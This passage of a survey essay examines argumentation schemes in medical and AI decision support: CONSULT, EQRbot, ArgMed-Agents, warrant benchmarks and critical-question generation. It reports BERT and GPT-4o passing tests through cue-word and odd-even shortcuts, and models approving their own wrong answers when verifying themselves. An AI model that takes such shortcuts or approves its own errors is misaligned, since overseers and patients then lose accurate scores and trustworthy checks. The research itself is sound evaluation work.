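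A template works better when the rule is short enough to include in full. In *Applying Metalevel Argumentation Frameworks to Support Medical Decision Making*, Kökciyan, Sassoon and colleagues describe an alert for Jane, a 60-year-old stroke survivor whose weekly average blood pressure is 142/86. The app explains that her systolic reading, the first number, is 142 and that readings between 134 and 150 raise an amber flag, so Jane can check both the number and the range.

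Jane also has back pain, for which the app proposes ibuprofen or naproxen. If she has told the app that she prefers ibuprofen, it can use that preference to choose between them. Both drugs can raise blood pressure and the risk of stroke, so many doctors would hesitate to give her either. The rule allows them unless her record contains a specific warning against them. An explanation that the drug reduces pain leaves out these risks. A healthcare professional on the project team had assessed the recommendations and explanations for correctness.

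### What a patient can ask next

CONSULT's first chatbot, Connie, offered fixed choices, such as reporting a symptom or asking for more detail. Castagna, Garton and colleagues (2023), in *EQRbot*, replaced it with a chatbot that accepts questions in the patient's own words. It builds on a form of dialogue that McBurney and Parsons had sketched, called Explanation-Question-Response. The scheme behind it combines the scheme for actions with the scheme for expert opinion:

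- Premise: the current state is R.
- Premise: someone acts on opinion α, from expert E in field F.
- Premise: this leads to a new state S.
- Premise: in S, proposition A is true (or false).
- Premise: this promotes value v.
- Conclusion: acting on α should make A true (or false) and promote v.

The example patient is Frida, who is pregnant and has a fever and headache from COVID-19. The expert is the NICE guidelines, whose opinion is that she should take paracetamol. The new state is less fever and pain, and the value is her wellbeing. The scheme has ten critical questions, including whether the expert is trustworthy, whether other experts agree and whether alternatives exist. Frida asks why the bot relies on NICE, why it chose that field of medicine and whether she could take something else. The bot answers the last question by saying that paracetamol is the most suitable drug because she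 is pregnant.

The bot asks Frida for the context of her question and then for the question itself. It removes common words, reduces the rest to their dictionary forms, and sends the stored explanation that matches best. Castagna and colleagues prove that this procedure is sound and complete for a cooperative user, but the proof assumes the user can ask again after a wrong match, so it doesn't guarantee that a given reply answers the question. Many standard lists of common words include "not", and a filter that used one would treat "Why paracetamol?" and "Why not paracetamol?" as the same question. The reply could then be a genuine part of the system's reasoning without answering Frida's question.

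Frida can ask for reasons, but her questions can't defeat an argument. The program computes the surviving arguments before the conversation starts, and the bot can't change its stored replies until she restarts it. If she typed that paracetamol had once given her a rash, the recommendation would stay the same. The bot also can't reliably refer back to an argument from earlier in the conversation. In 2023, Castagna and colleagues left a full dialogue protocol, with a record of each side's commitments, for future work.

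### What the user studies measured

Patients, carers and clinicians helped shape CONSULT through focus groups and the design work described in Balatsoukas, Porat and colleagues (2019), *User involvement in the design of a data-driven self-management decision support tool*. One of their concerns was that a ten-minute appointment leaves too little time to make sense of the data and discuss the options. The 2021 schemes came from interviews with one GP, who then checked the results on the case studies. Sassoon and colleagues concluded that the schemes accurately summarise this GP's approach, and planned to compare the schemes' results with the decisions of a panel of GPs.

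*In the wild pilot usability assessment of a connected health system*, by Balatsoukas, Kokciyan and colleagues, describes a pilot of the app itself. Six healthy volunteers, all students or staff at King's College London, used it for seven days. After a day of training, they spent three days with the chatbot and three without it, in random order. The researchers logged what the volunteers did and interviewed each of them twice.

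The volunteers liked seeing all their readings in one place and liked that the chatbot started conversations. But they had trouble interpreting the data, especially the heart traces, and wanted the chatbot to talk more like a GP. The logs showed no difference in use with and without the chatbot. The volunteers most often opened the blood pressure and heart rate charts and the note-taking tab.

These findings concern usability. Balatsoukas and colleagues do not report testing whether anyone understood a recommendation, had good grounds for trusting it or could spot a wrong one. Healthy volunteers also had little reason to question advice about treatment after a stroke.

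The Health Research Authority's *CONSULT User study version 1.0* records that a larger study received a favourable ethics opinion in August 2019. The researchers planned to recruit 40 stroke survivors or carers to use both versions of the app over 17 days, and to measure usability, engagement, use of information and perceived usefulness. CONSULT's *Participant Information sheet* (2023) describes a study with the same title and length, in which participants would wear the sensors but see synthetic readings in the app. Neither document contains results. Castagna and colleagues also planned a two-week study of their chatbot, to record how often patients used it, what they asked and how satisfied they were.

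Satisfaction is a poor measure of whether people catch errors, because a fluent explanation of a bad recommendation may satisfy them more than an awkward explanation of a good one. Researchers could test error-catching directly by giving GPs cases with a few planted faults, such as the leftover argument for Rachel's diuretic. Half the GPs would see only the recommendation, and the other half would also see the argument and its critical questions. The researchers would count how many faults each group found and how many sound recommendations it wrongly rejected. They could run a similar test with patients using the synthetic readings from the 2023 study.

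### How intensive-care doctors argue

CONSULT's designers adapted Walton's general schemes, whereas Moss, Sleeman and Kinsella, in *Persuasive Argument Schemes for Clinical Conflict Resolution*, drew schemes from what doctors said. Senior intensive-care clinicians had separately checked patient data for anomalies, such as an unexpected response to a drug, and had often picked out different ones. The researchers then asked two pairs of these clinicians to discuss their disagreements. One pair discussed nine and the other eleven.

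In one discussion, a patient's heart was pumping more blood after a dose of noradrenaline, which the first clinician had found surprising:

1. The second clinician suggests that the patient's blood vessels had widened and the heart rate had gone up.
2. The first checks the data and finds no rise in heart rate.
3. The second repeats that the vessels had widened, and proposes checking the resistance to blood flow.
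4. The resistance readings support this, as does the patient's treatment with another drug, vasopressin.
5. The first clinician agrees.

The clinicians test a possible cause by looking for its other effects. Moss and colleagues turn this into a scheme in which a cause explains the surprising observation and also has a second effect. The matching critical question is whether the second effect appears in the data.

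CONSULT's closest equivalent is its scheme for deciding whether a treatment caused a symptom. The scheme's questions are how satisfactory an explanation is, how it compares with the alternatives and whether to run more tests. These would fit the clinicians' discussion, but they don't specify what to look for. A more useful question would be whether Rachel's headache began after her first dose, or whether it stops when she stops taking the drug. The GP's answer would then include evidence, whereas in the case study the GP only judges that the CCB did or didn't cause the headache.

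The comparison is limited because the intensive-care clinicians were explaining what had happened to a patient, while CONSULT mostly helps people choose a treatment. Moss and colleagues also built their schemes from these transcripts, so the schemes would be expected to fit them. They left the comparison with existing schemes for later. Agreement between the pair also doesn't prove that their explanation was right.

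The researchers also excluded disagreements in which a clinician's comment contradicted the data. In one, a clinician reported a rise in heart rate when the rate had fallen. Excluding them was reasonable for a study of how experts settle differences of opinion, but these cases could have shown whether a colleague's questions catch a plain mistake.

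## Unstated warrants: two tests of language models

The agents in the earlier cases mostly worked from rules that people had written, so an auditor could look up the warrant for a decision. A language model has no such rules. It learns from text, and writers usually leave their warrants out because readers can fill them in. Researchers have tested whether models can fill them in too. In one test, a model picks the warrant an argument relies on, and in another, it writes the critical questions an argument should face.

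### Choosing the missing warrant

Habernal, Wachsmuth and colleagues (2017), in *The Argument Reasoning Comprehension Task*, built a test from readers' comments on the debate pages of the *New York Times*. Each item has a reason, a claim, a short description of the debate and two possible warrants. One item comes from a debate about whether marijuana leads people to more dangerous drugs:

- Reason: Milk isn't a gateway drug even though most people drink it as children.
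- Claim: Marijuana is not a gateway drug.
- Option 1: Milk is similar to marijuana.
- Option 2: Milk is not marijuana.

The right answer is option 1, even though option 1 is silly and option 2 is plainly true. The task is to find the assumption that the commenter's argument depends on, and this argument works only if milk and marijuana are alike.

Earlier researchers had asked people to write down missing warrants freely, and the answers varied widely. Habernal and colleagues had crowd workers take a detour instead. One commenter thought it should be illegal to declaw cats, because they need their claws for defence and instinct. In outline, the workers did this:

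1. They identified the commenter's claim and cut the reason down to its gist.
2. They kept the reason but reversed the claim, so that declawing should be legal.
3. They wrote a warrant that would make this odd argument work: most house cats don't face enemies.
4. They changed that warrant as little as possible so that it supported the original claim: most house cats face enemies.
5. They checked that only one of the two warrants fitted the original argument, and an expert settled the disputed cases.

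This turned 5,000 comments into 1,970 items. A critic can now ask whether house cats really face enemies. But the crowd reconstructed the warrant, and the commenter may have been thinking of something else, such as the pain of the operation.

The researchers gave 173 people ten questions each, and the average score was 79.8%. Those with extensive training in reasoning or argumentation averaged 90.9%, while knowing the topic made almost no difference. The best of the researchers' own neural networks scored 56%, and random guessing would score 50%.

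### How BERT scored 77%

BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, did much better. Niven and Kao trained it on the task 20 times for *Probing Neural Network Comprehension of Natural Language Arguments* (2019). The best run scored 77%, three points below the average for untrained people, and the median run scored 71%. The results surprised them because many items seem to need background knowledge that BERT had not been given.

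They found an explanation in the wording of the warrants. For any word k, they counted the items in which k appears in one of the two warrants but not in the other. They called this count the word's applicability, α_k, and used it to define two other measures:

- Coverage, ξ_k = α_k / n, is the share of all n items to which the word applies.
- Productivity, π_k, is the share of those α_k items in which the warrant containing the word is the right one.

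A word with a productivity above 50% helps a model guess. Across the whole dataset, "not" has a coverage of 64% and a productivity of 61%. Someone who chose the warrant with "not" when the word applied, and tossed a coin otherwise, would score about 57% without reading the arguments. The pattern probably comes from how the workers wrote the warrants, since the easiest small change that reverses a sentence is to add or remove "not".

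"Not" can't account for BERT's score by itself, because its productivity in the test items was only 52%. Other common words, such as "is", "do" and "are", also predicted the answer to some extent, as did pairs such as "will not", and BERT could combine these cues. To measure their joint effect, Niven and Kao removed the reasons and claims and trained BERT on the warrants alone. The best run still scored 71%, although the task should have been impossible without an argument to match the warrants to.

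They attribute the remaining six points to further cues in the reasons and claims. Adding only the reasons to the warrants raised BERT's best score by four points, and adding only the claims raised it by two. These gains add up to six, but they are weak evidence because they come from comparing the best of several unstable runs. On average, BERT did worse with either addition than with the warrants alone. Their next experiment is much more convincing.

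### Balancing the cues

The design of the dataset made it possible to cancel the cues. The wrong warrant in each item supports the opposite claim, so Niven and Kao could add a mirrored copy of the item in which that claim is the one to defend:

| | Original item | Mirrored copy |
|---|---|---|
| Reason | People can choose not to use Google | The same |
| Claim | Google is not a harmful monopoly | Google is a harmful monopoly |
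| Right warrant | Rival search engines do not send people on to Google | Rival search engines all send people on to Google |
| Wrong warrant | Rival search engines all send people on to Google | Rival search engines do not send people on to Google |

Each warrant is now correct in only one of the two items. A model that uses only the warrants will choose the same one both times, so it gets exactly one item right, whatever words it relies on. To do better, it has to use the claim as well.

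On the balanced test set, BERT scored 53% at best and 50% on average. Its earlier score had therefore come from shortcut learning, in which a model learns a pattern that predicts the answers in its data but not the skill the test is meant to measure.

So a model can choose the right warrant without relying on it. In the original Google item, BERT could have picked the right option because it contains "not". An accurate explanation of that choice would mention that word and not search engines. An auditor who saw BERT choose correctly in three out of four cases would naturally think that it had followed the arguments.

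Niven and Kao conclude that BERT had learned nothing about argument comprehension. That fairly describes the model they trained, but its training items rewarded reliance on cues, so the result doesn't show what BERT could have learned from better items. The balanced set doesn't rule out every shortcut either. When they also trained BERT on mirrored items, it scored above chance, and they traced the gain to patterns linking words in the claims to words in the warrants.

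### What newer models do

*ArgBench* (Ajjour, Quensel and colleagues, 2026) includes the task among 46 argumentation tasks and reports results for 11 models, including GPT-4.1 and Llama 3.3. Its reasoning score averages the choice of warrants with four other tasks, on personal attacks, fallacies and argumentation schemes. The larger of two DeepSeek-R1 models scored 0.29 out of 1 on this average when given no examples. This is weak evidence of how well the model chooses warrants, because one of the fallacy tasks has 13 possible labels and could lower the average. A model that answers from a prompt, without training on the dataset, has less chance to learn its cue words. But the items have been public for years, so a newer model may have been trained on them and their answers.

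*Parameterized Argumentation-based Reasoning Tasks for Benchmarking Generative Language Models* (2025) reports shortcuts in newer models too, on a related task. Each argument attacks the one before it, like the four arguments about valve 4, and the model has to decide whether the first one stands. It stands only if the number of arguments is odd. OpenAI's GPT-4o did fairly well on odd-length chains of up to 25 arguments but poorly on even-length chains of four or more. It tended to accept the first argument regardless of the attacks, which gives the right answer whenever the number is odd.

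OpenAI's o1-preview, which reasons at length before it answers, got all 75 of its chains right. Its output sometimes mentioned the odd-even pattern. Counting the arguments works for a chain but fails when a dispute branches. If a proposal faces two separate objections and nobody answers either, there are three arguments, an odd number, yet the proposal still falls.

Choosing between two warrants is easier than writing one. Ryu, Chu and colleagues (2026), in *Argument Reconstruction as Supervision for Critical Thinking in LLMs*, had models rewrite arguments as complete lists of premises, including the unstated ones. They took the arguments from newspapers, debating handbooks and other sources, and about 41% of the premises in their final dataset were implicit. To check a list, a model translated it into formal logic and a program tested whether the conclusion followed:

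| Model | Valid, with extended reasoning | Valid, without it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 80.8% | 51.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 60.8% | 59.2% |

Stronger models have appeared since, so current scores are probably higher. More importantly, a list can pass this check without containing a useful warrant. Ryu and colleagues allow a model to complete a non-deductive argument with the premise that if the other premises are true, the conclusion is true. At the water main, that premise would be "if the sensor reads 9.4 bar, valve 4 should be shut". It makes the argument valid but only repeats the step the second agent was asking about.

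They also had Claude Sonnet 4.5 compare reconstructions for what they call faithfulness, meaning how well each one captured the original argument, not whether it reflected the system's own reasons. An older program, designed for reviews of conference papers, produced valid reconstructions every time but won only 21.4% of its decided comparisons with the researchers' new program. GPT-5.2 with extended reasoning won 48.8% of its decided comparisons with the new program. The judge's verdicts were right in 89.5% of the cases that people checked, but the new program also ran on Claude Sonnet 4.5, so the judge may have favoured its own style.

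*A Resource for Enthymeme Detection in Controversial Political Discourse* (2026) has a better safeguard against empty premises. Its annotators also fill in an argument until its conclusion follows, but they take the linking rule from an argumentation scheme. For Mary's statement about smoking, this would be the "role to know" rule, which a critic can question.

In all of this work, the conclusion comes before the warrant. *Making Implicit Premises Explicit in Logical Understanding of Enthymemes* (2026) gave DeepSeek v3.2 a premise and a claim and asked it for one, two or three linking steps. The paper used the same method to obtain premises that fail to support the claim. A model that can write good or bad links on request can find a possible warrant, but this doesn't show that anyone used that warrant to reach the claim.

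### Questions from schemes and questions from models

A model can also expose a warrant by generating a question about whether it holds. In *Critical Questions Generation*, Calvo Figueras and Agerri (2024) compared two sources of critical questions for 21 contributions to political debates, some from the 2016 US election and some from the BBC radio programme *Moral Maze*. People had already labelled the argumentation schemes in these texts. For the first source, the researchers filled in Walton's question templates by hand, producing 129 questions. For the second, they had two open models, Llama 2 and Zephyr, write 495 questions.

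One speaker argued that money did not flow into industry because a form of capitalism wasn't producing enough surplus in the developed world. The template for argument from cause to effect includes a question directly about the warrant, which is how strong the generalisation from low surpluses to low investment is. One of the model-written questions was how to define and measure "sufficient surpluses".

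Calvo Figueras and Agerri kept a model's question only if it was relevant to the text, concerned one of the labelled arguments, and could have an answer that made the argument less acceptable. Only 137 of the 495 questions (28%) passed. Many of the others brought in new topics, attacked positions that the speaker did not hold, or could have been asked about any argument. Results were worse when the prompt explained what a critical question is. Zephyr's share of relevant questions fell from 68% to 29%, as the model produced questions such as "What assumptions is the argument making?"

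Some of the 137 questions applied to more than one argument, so they made 207 pairs of a question and an argument. Only 52 of these pairs, a quarter, matched a question from the templates. Looked at from the other side, at least 77 of the 129 template questions had no match from either model. The two sources also tended to ask about different things:

| What the question is about | From templates | From models | Matches |
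|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence | 31 | 55 | 17 |
| Link between premises and conclusion | 35 | 43 | 10 |
| Consequences | 14 | 35 | 19 |
| Definitions | 0 | 34 | 0 |
| Exceptions | 23 | 7 | 5 |
| The source | 14 | 6 | 3 |
| Alternatives | 6 | 7 | 0 |
| Other | 6 | 20 | 0 |

The templates did not address definitions at all. This gap mattered in the case of Alice, where an agent recorded her husband's smoke as evidence that she smoked. A question about what "smoking" covers would have caught the error.

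The models mostly missed questions about exceptions and sources, which make up 29% of the template questions but only 6% of the models' questions. This is the more serious omission for an audit, because these questions test whether a sound rule applies to the case. The comparison may slightly understate the models' performance, since it excluded any question that fitted none of the labelled arguments, and the labels may be incomplete. Both models were also small and are now old.

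### The 2025 contest

For a larger test, Calvo Figueras and Agerri (2025), in *Benchmarking Critical Questions Generation*, collected 220 texts and nearly 5,000 questions, some from templates and some from Llama 3. Journalists and fact-checkers gave each question one of three labels:

- Useful: an answer could damage one of the speaker's arguments.
- Unhelpful: the question makes sense but is unlikely to do any damage.
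- Invalid: the question can't challenge the arguments, for instance because it misreads them, changes the subject or would suit any text.

The annotators agreed only moderately. Their score was 0.54 on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect.

Thirty-four of the texts became the test set for a contest in 2025. *Overview of the Critical Questions Generation Shared Task* (Calvo Figueras, Bengoetxea and colleagues, 2025) reports that 13 teams entered. Each team's system had to write three questions per text and was scored on the percentage that were useful. A program gave each question the label of the most similar question in the dataset. If none was similar enough, the organisers labelled the question themselves, but only for each team's best entry.

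This hand labelling changed the winner. The team COGNAC led on the automatic score with 61.8%, while ELLIS Alicante had 50.0%. But 28% of ELLIS Alicante's questions resembled nothing in the dataset, and many of those turned out to be useful. After the labelling, ELLIS Alicante finished first with 67.6% and COGNAC second with 62.7%. The better of the organisers' two baselines, a model with a simple prompt, scored 52.9%.

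*ELLIS Alicante at CQs-Gen 2025* (Favero, Frases and colleagues, 2025) describes the winning system. A questioner model writes eight questions, four with the relevant schemes in its instructions and four without, and a judge model picks the best three. The winning entry used GPT-4o for both roles.

The judge was the weaker part. In trials with smaller models, 59.3% of the judge's picks were useful, compared with 55.9% when three questions were picked at random. A perfect judge would have reached 93.5%, so the candidates nearly always included enough useful questions, but the judge often did not pick them.

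Turkstra, Nabhani and Al-Khatib (2025) found the same weakness in the models they used to sort questions for *TriLLaMA at CQs-Gen 2025*. The models called 75% to 85% of the questions useful, but of those that received an official verdict or a failed match, only 44% were confirmed as useful. When Calvo Figueras and Agerri had models apply the three labels directly, the models' agreement with people never rose above 0.1. This is a bad sign for audits that let a model decide which objections deserve an answer.

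A "useful" label also doesn't prove that a model found the weak point in an argument. About half the questions from two Qwen models followed one of two patterns, one of which asks what evidence the speaker provides for a claim. Claude 3.5 Sonnet relied on a similar pattern and still had the best average of the 11 models in the benchmark, at 56.7%. It was better at choosing which claim to ask about, which takes some skill. But almost any claim in a debate could use more evidence, so a model can score points with this pattern much as BERT did with "not".

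The systems made more basic errors on the hardest texts. In one, Hillary Clinton explains that she opposed an agreement once she had seen its terms, but she doesn't name the agreement. Many systems made up the missing detail. In another, the moderator Lester Holt presses Donald Trump about a false claim. The task was to question Holt's argument, but many systems questioned Trump instead.

### Whether the schemes helped

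The results of the contest don't settle whether schemes help, because the entries differed in so many other ways:

| Entry | Score | Schemes | Model |
|---|---|---|---|
| ELLIS Alicante | 67.6 | For half the candidates | GPT-4o |
| COGNAC | 62.7 | Unclear | GPT-4o-mini |
| StateCloud | 59.8 | No | Three open models |
| DayDreamer | 58.8 | Throughout | GPT-4o-mini |
| Webis | 56.9 | Tried and dropped | Gemma 2 and Phi-4 |
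| TriLLaMA | 55.9 | No | Llama 3.1 |
| Mind_Matrix | 55.9 | No | A version of Llama 3 |
| Tdnguyen | 52.0 | No | GPT-4o |
| CUET_SR34 | 48.0 | Names only | Llama 3 |

Calvo Figueras and colleagues stress that three of the top four teams benefited from schemes. They count COGNAC among the three but say its best entry relied on sample questions from similar debates. All three teams also used GPT-4o or its smaller version. The model can't fully explain their results, since Tdnguyen used GPT-4o without schemes and scored below the baseline. But that entry also lacked a judge, so the missing schemes may not be what lowered its score. Some of the gaps between teams are also tiny, with StateCloud beating DayDreamer by one question out of 102.

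*DayDreamer at CQs-Gen 2025* (Zhou, Saadat-Yazdi and Kökciyan, 2025) describes the system that followed the theory most closely. The system first fills in the scheme's template to make the argument's premises and conclusion explicit, then writes questions. Its questions were among the least varied in the contest. It also did poorly on two of the best-known schemes, practical reasoning and expert opinion, and the organisers attributed this to the quality of the scheme descriptions.

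Kanadan, Kiesel and colleagues (2025), in *Webis at CQs-Gen 2025*, dropped schemes because the schemes made the questions rigid and, the team said, lowered performance. But their figures show no loss from the schemes themselves, since Gemma 2 scored 72% on the practice data both with and without them. Mahmud, Hossain and colleagues (2025), in *Mind_Matrix at CQs-Gen 2025*, also wrote a prompt based on schemes, but their final system learned from a few sample questions instead.

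The cleanest comparison comes from Favero and colleagues, who kept the same two small models and changed only the instructions:

| Instructions to the questioner | Useful questions |
|---|---|
| No schemes | 57.7% |
| All relevant schemes in one prompt | 56.5% |
| One scheme per prompt | 51.6% |
| Half with schemes, half without | 62.4% |

The mixture helped, although schemes alone did not. In the mixed version, 81% of the questions the judge picked were written with schemes, which fits the earlier finding that templates and models reveal different faults. But the gain may be smaller than it looks, because the mixed version gave the judge more candidates to choose from, and the same setup averaged only 57.2% when the researchers ran it on all the practice texts.

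Most of these systems also had an advantage that an agent in a real dispute wouldn't have, because the dataset included scheme labels assigned by people.

### The warrant behind a model's own answer

In the first test, the researchers supply both warrants, so a model never has to write one. The contest requires a model to write something, but about an argument made by a politician or a radio panellist. Even the models that reconstructed whole arguments were explaining how somebody else had reached a conclusion. An auditor at the waterworks needs the rule the agent itself used to get from a pressure reading to an order. A model could do well on all of these tests without being able to state that rule.

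Researchers could adapt the existing items to find out. They might ask a model whether declawing cats should be illegal, and then ask for the rule behind its answer. If it replies that cats need their claws to defend themselves against enemies, the researchers would ask the first question again, specifying that the cats live indoors and never meet another animal. In a control version, they would specify only that the cats are grey.

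If the answer changes for the indoor cats but not for the grey ones, that is some evidence that the model used the rule it stated. If the answer never changes, the model may have had other reasons it didn't mention, and the researchers would have to ask about those and vary them too. *Measuring AI Accountability Through Argumentation Analysis* (2026) probes for such reasons in a related way, by asking models critical questions about their own verdicts.

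The version of BERT that scored 77% would probably have done badly on a test like this. Changing the example so that the cats are indoors would likely have had little effect on its choice of warrant, but removing a "not" might have reversed it.

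## Language models questioning each other's arguments: ArgMed-Agents

In ArgMed-Agents, several copies of one language model argue over a medical decision. One copy proposes a treatment, and another asks the critical questions that apply to it. Hong, Xiao and colleagues (2024) tested the system on medical exam questions. Models in the 2025 contest questioned the arguments of politicians and radio panellists, whereas the model in ArgMed-Agents questions an argument it has just written for its own decision, so the answers can change that decision.

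### Three roles for one model

Hong and colleagues used the same model, GPT-3.5 or GPT-4, for three roles and gave each role a different prompt. The generator writes arguments, the verifier questions them, and the reasoner works out which ones survive. The main scheme is nearly identical to CONSULT's scheme for a proposed treatment: given the patient's facts F, decision D promotes goal G, so D should be considered. Of its four critical questions, only those about side effects and alternatives match CONSULT's:

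1. Is there any evidence that D promotes G?
2. Has D caused side effects in the patient?
3. Can D achieve G?
4. Are there alternative decisions that would achieve G?

CONSULT's programmers turned a clinical guideline into rules by hand. In ArgMed-Agents, the generator takes the patient's facts from the exam question and its medical knowledge from the model's training. This saves a lot of work, but the step from F to D depends on a learned warrant. An auditor can read the claim that a drug prevents headaches but can't look up a rule behind it.

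The agents work in a loop:

1. The generator fills in the scheme with a decision.
2. The verifier asks itself the critical questions about this argument and answers them.
3. If an answer counts against the argument, the verifier sends its reason to the generator, which writes a new argument based on it.
4. The verifier questions the new argument in the same way. The exchange ends when it accepts an argument or the dialogue reaches its limit.
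5. The reasoner puts the arguments and attacks into a graph. A symbolic solver, an ordinary program with no language model in it, finds the sets of arguments that survive.

Arguments for different decisions always attack each other, since the patient gets only one. An argument for a decision cannot attack an argument about a fact, which is sensible because wanting to prescribe a drug is no reason to doubt that it has side effects.

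The attacks themselves are less reliable. ArgMed-Agents defines whatever the generator writes after a rejection as an attack on the argument that the verifier rejected. If the new argument doesn't actually counter the rejected one, the solver still counts it as an attack, so the graph is wrong even though the solver's calculation is correct.

### Two drugs for one headache

One of the exam questions concerns an 18-year-old woman with recurrent headaches, usually on one side and worse with light and noise. She also has essential tremor, a condition that makes the hands shake. The question is which drug would prevent the headaches. ArgMed-Agents produced five arguments:

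- A: consider valproic acid, a drug for epilepsy.
- B: consider propranolol, a beta-blocker.
- C: consider verapamil, a calcium channel blocker.
- D: valproic acid can damage the liver and harm an unborn child.
- E: valproic acid could make her tremor worse.

D and E attack A, while A, B and C all attack one another. Dung's calculation then goes as follows:

1. F(∅) = {D, E}, the arguments that nothing attacks.
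2. F({D, E}) = {D, E}. A is defeated, but B and C still attack each other, so neither comes in.

The grounded extension therefore contains no drug. ArgMed-Agents instead uses the largest admissible sets, as CONSULT did for Baula. There are two, {B, D, E} and {C, D, E}, so propranolol and verapamil both remain options.

An exam question has one right answer, and the patient's tremor is a good reason to choose propranolol, which doctors also prescribe for tremor. In the graph, the tremor counts against valproic acid but doesn't put propranolol ahead of verapamil. The fourth critical question introduces alternatives but doesn't compare them. Hong and colleagues don't explain how the system chooses between the two remaining drugs. That choice happens outside the graph, so an auditor could trace why the woman didn't get valproic acid, but not why she got one of the remaining drugs rather than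 the other.

### Exam scores and predictable decisions

Hong and colleagues compared ArgMed-Agents with direct answering and with chain of thought, in which the model writes out its steps before answering. They used 300 questions each from MedQA, a collection of multiple-choice questions from medical licensing exams, and PubMedQA, a collection of yes/no/maybe questions about the abstracts of research papers. The last column comes from a separate study of explanations.

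| Model | Method | MedQA | PubMedQA | Decisions predicted from the record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | Direct answer | 52.7% | 68.4% | 53% |
| GPT-3.5 | Chain of thought | 48.0% | 71.5% | 59% |
| GPT-3.5 | ArgMed-Agents | 62.1% | 78.3% | 87% |
| GPT-4 | Direct answer | 67.8% | 72.9% | 68% |
| GPT-4 | Chain of thought | 71.4% | 77.2% | 73% |
| GPT-4 | ArgMed-Agents | 83.3% | 81.6% | 91% |

Both models are long out of date, so only the differences between methods still matter. ArgMed-Agents scored highest in every comparison. With GPT-4 on PubMedQA, its lead over chain of thought was about 13 questions out of 300, which could be due to chance, but its lead on MedQA was much larger. However, ArgMed-Agents called the model many more times per question than the other methods did, and Hong and colleagues did not give those methods the same amount of computation.

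To evaluate the explanations, the researchers tested how well a user could predict a system's decision from its reasoning. They fine-tuned a language model, in place of users, to read the records of 100 MedQA questions and predict each decision. For ArgMed-Agents, the record included the whole dialogue and the graph. ArgMed-Agents scored close to the 95% achieved by an older decision support system, which the team had built from explicit guideline rules.

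This shows that the record and the decision agree. But a graph that contains the surviving arguments nearly reveals the decision, and a predictable decision can still be made for a bad reason. The scores for direct answers are also oddly close to the same models' exam accuracy (53% against 52.7%, and 68% against 67.8%). An evaluator that ignored the explanations and picked the right exam answers would produce that pattern. It may be a coincidence, but a control that gave the evaluator only the questions would have shown whether it was.

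### When no decision survives

Hong and colleagues conjecture that the system has made a reasoning error if and only if no decision survives. If they are right, doctors could trust every answer the system gives and take over whenever it gives none.

The conjecture implies that an empty result always means an error. Hong and colleagues examined the cases without a surviving decision and found identifiable errors in 63% of them. They attributed 76% of these errors to conflicting knowledge and 24% to missing knowledge. They present this as preliminary support, but the other 37% of cases are counterexamples unless they contained errors that nobody spotted. Every drug has side effects, so a verifier can defeat every option by correctly naming one for each drug, although a doctor would still prescribe the least harmful.

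The conjecture also implies that whenever the system makes an error, no decision survives, and this implication matters more for safety. With GPT-4, the system missed about 50 of the 300 MedQA questions, but Hong and colleagues don't report how many of those had a surviving decision. The graph's rules give good reason to expect that some did. Arguments for rival drugs attack each other equally, so even a wrong drug always survives unless an argument about a fact defeats it.

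### A fact that both copies lack

Suppose the woman's notes also mention that she sometimes uses a blue inhaler. In Britain, a blue inhaler usually contains salbutamol, which relieves asthma, and propranolol can set off a dangerous asthma attack. A doctor who knew this would add another argument:

- H: the inhaler suggests asthma, so propranolol could be dangerous.

H attacks B. The calculation now gives F(∅) = {D, E, H} and then F({D, E, H}) = {C, D, E, H}, which leaves verapamil as the only drug.

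Suppose the model has never connected blue inhalers with asthma. The generator proposes propranolol. The verifier asks all four questions, including the one about side effects, but finds nothing wrong because it is the same model and lacks the same fact. H therefore never enters the graph. Propranolol survives, and anyone who breaks the tie by considering her tremor will choose it. The log records that the verifier asked and answered every question, and by the conjecture, propranolol's survival means that there was no error.

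Current models would probably recognise the inhaler, but a drug interaction discovered after a model's training could cause the same failure. The solver can't prevent this, because it works only with the arguments it receives.

Experiments confirm that models have trouble seeing their own mistakes. In *Verification Mirage*, Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had six small open models answer questions about medical images and then judge their own answers in a fresh session. On average, the models accepted 71.0% of their wrong answers. General leniency doesn't fully explain this. Each model also judged the other models' wrong answers without knowing which model had written them, and its odds of accepting a wrong answer were 2.3 to 8.5 times as high when the answer was its own.

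Hiding the proposed answer and having the verifier solve the problem from scratch didn't help much. When the original answer was wrong, the new attempt repeated the error or gave an answer compatible with it 79.0% of the time. Even after five rounds of feedback, at least two-thirds of the initially wrong answers in every dataset were still wrong and had the verifier's approval. Medical images are especially hard, since the researchers found much less false acceptance with everyday images.

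Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, found a similar pattern in a study of 37 models on nine mostly text-based benchmarks. Models gained least from checking their own answers and most from checks by a model of another family. The study measured the gain as the accuracy of the answers the verifier accepts minus the accuracy of all answers. If 70% of a model's answers are right, and 80% of those the verifier accepts are right, the gain is 10 percentage points, while a verifier that accepts everything has a gain of zero.

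Using a different model as the verifier therefore seems an easy way to catch some other errors, though the second model is still far from independent. In *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026), separate review sessions of one model shared 52 to 62% of their findings, while sessions of different models shared 37 to 46%. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that errors are more alike among models from the same developer, and also among more accurate models. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found less benefit in changing providers, since models judging other models' answers were about as correlated across providers as within one.

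Giving a verifier new information may help more than using a new model. *VeriHarness* (2026) points out that a verifier can improve on its own model's work by comparing several attempts, concentrating on one claim, or looking something up. If the verifier had to check every item in the woman's notes against a drug reference, it could find H without already knowing it. Jin and colleagues improved results somewhat by narrowing the verifier's task. They turned the disagreement between two answers into a small question about the image, and a fresh copy of the model answered it without seeing either answer. This caught 23.9% of the wrongly accepted answers but also overturned 12.1% of the rightly accepted ones.

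### Eight questions about a plan

Three of CONSULT's researchers tried critical questions on a single model's reasoning. Castagna, Sassoon and Parsons (2024), in *Critical-Questions-of-Thought*, based eight questions on the parts of Toulmin's model:

| Part of the argument | Questions about the reasoning |
|---|---|
| Data | Does it start with clearly defined premises? Do evidence or accepted facts support them? |
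| Warrant | Does it connect premises to conclusions logically? Are the connections valid? |
| Warrant and backing | Does it avoid fallacies? |
| Claim | Does the conclusion follow from the premises? |
| Backing | Is it consistent with established knowledge? |
| Claim, qualifier and rebuttal | Is the conclusion plausible? |

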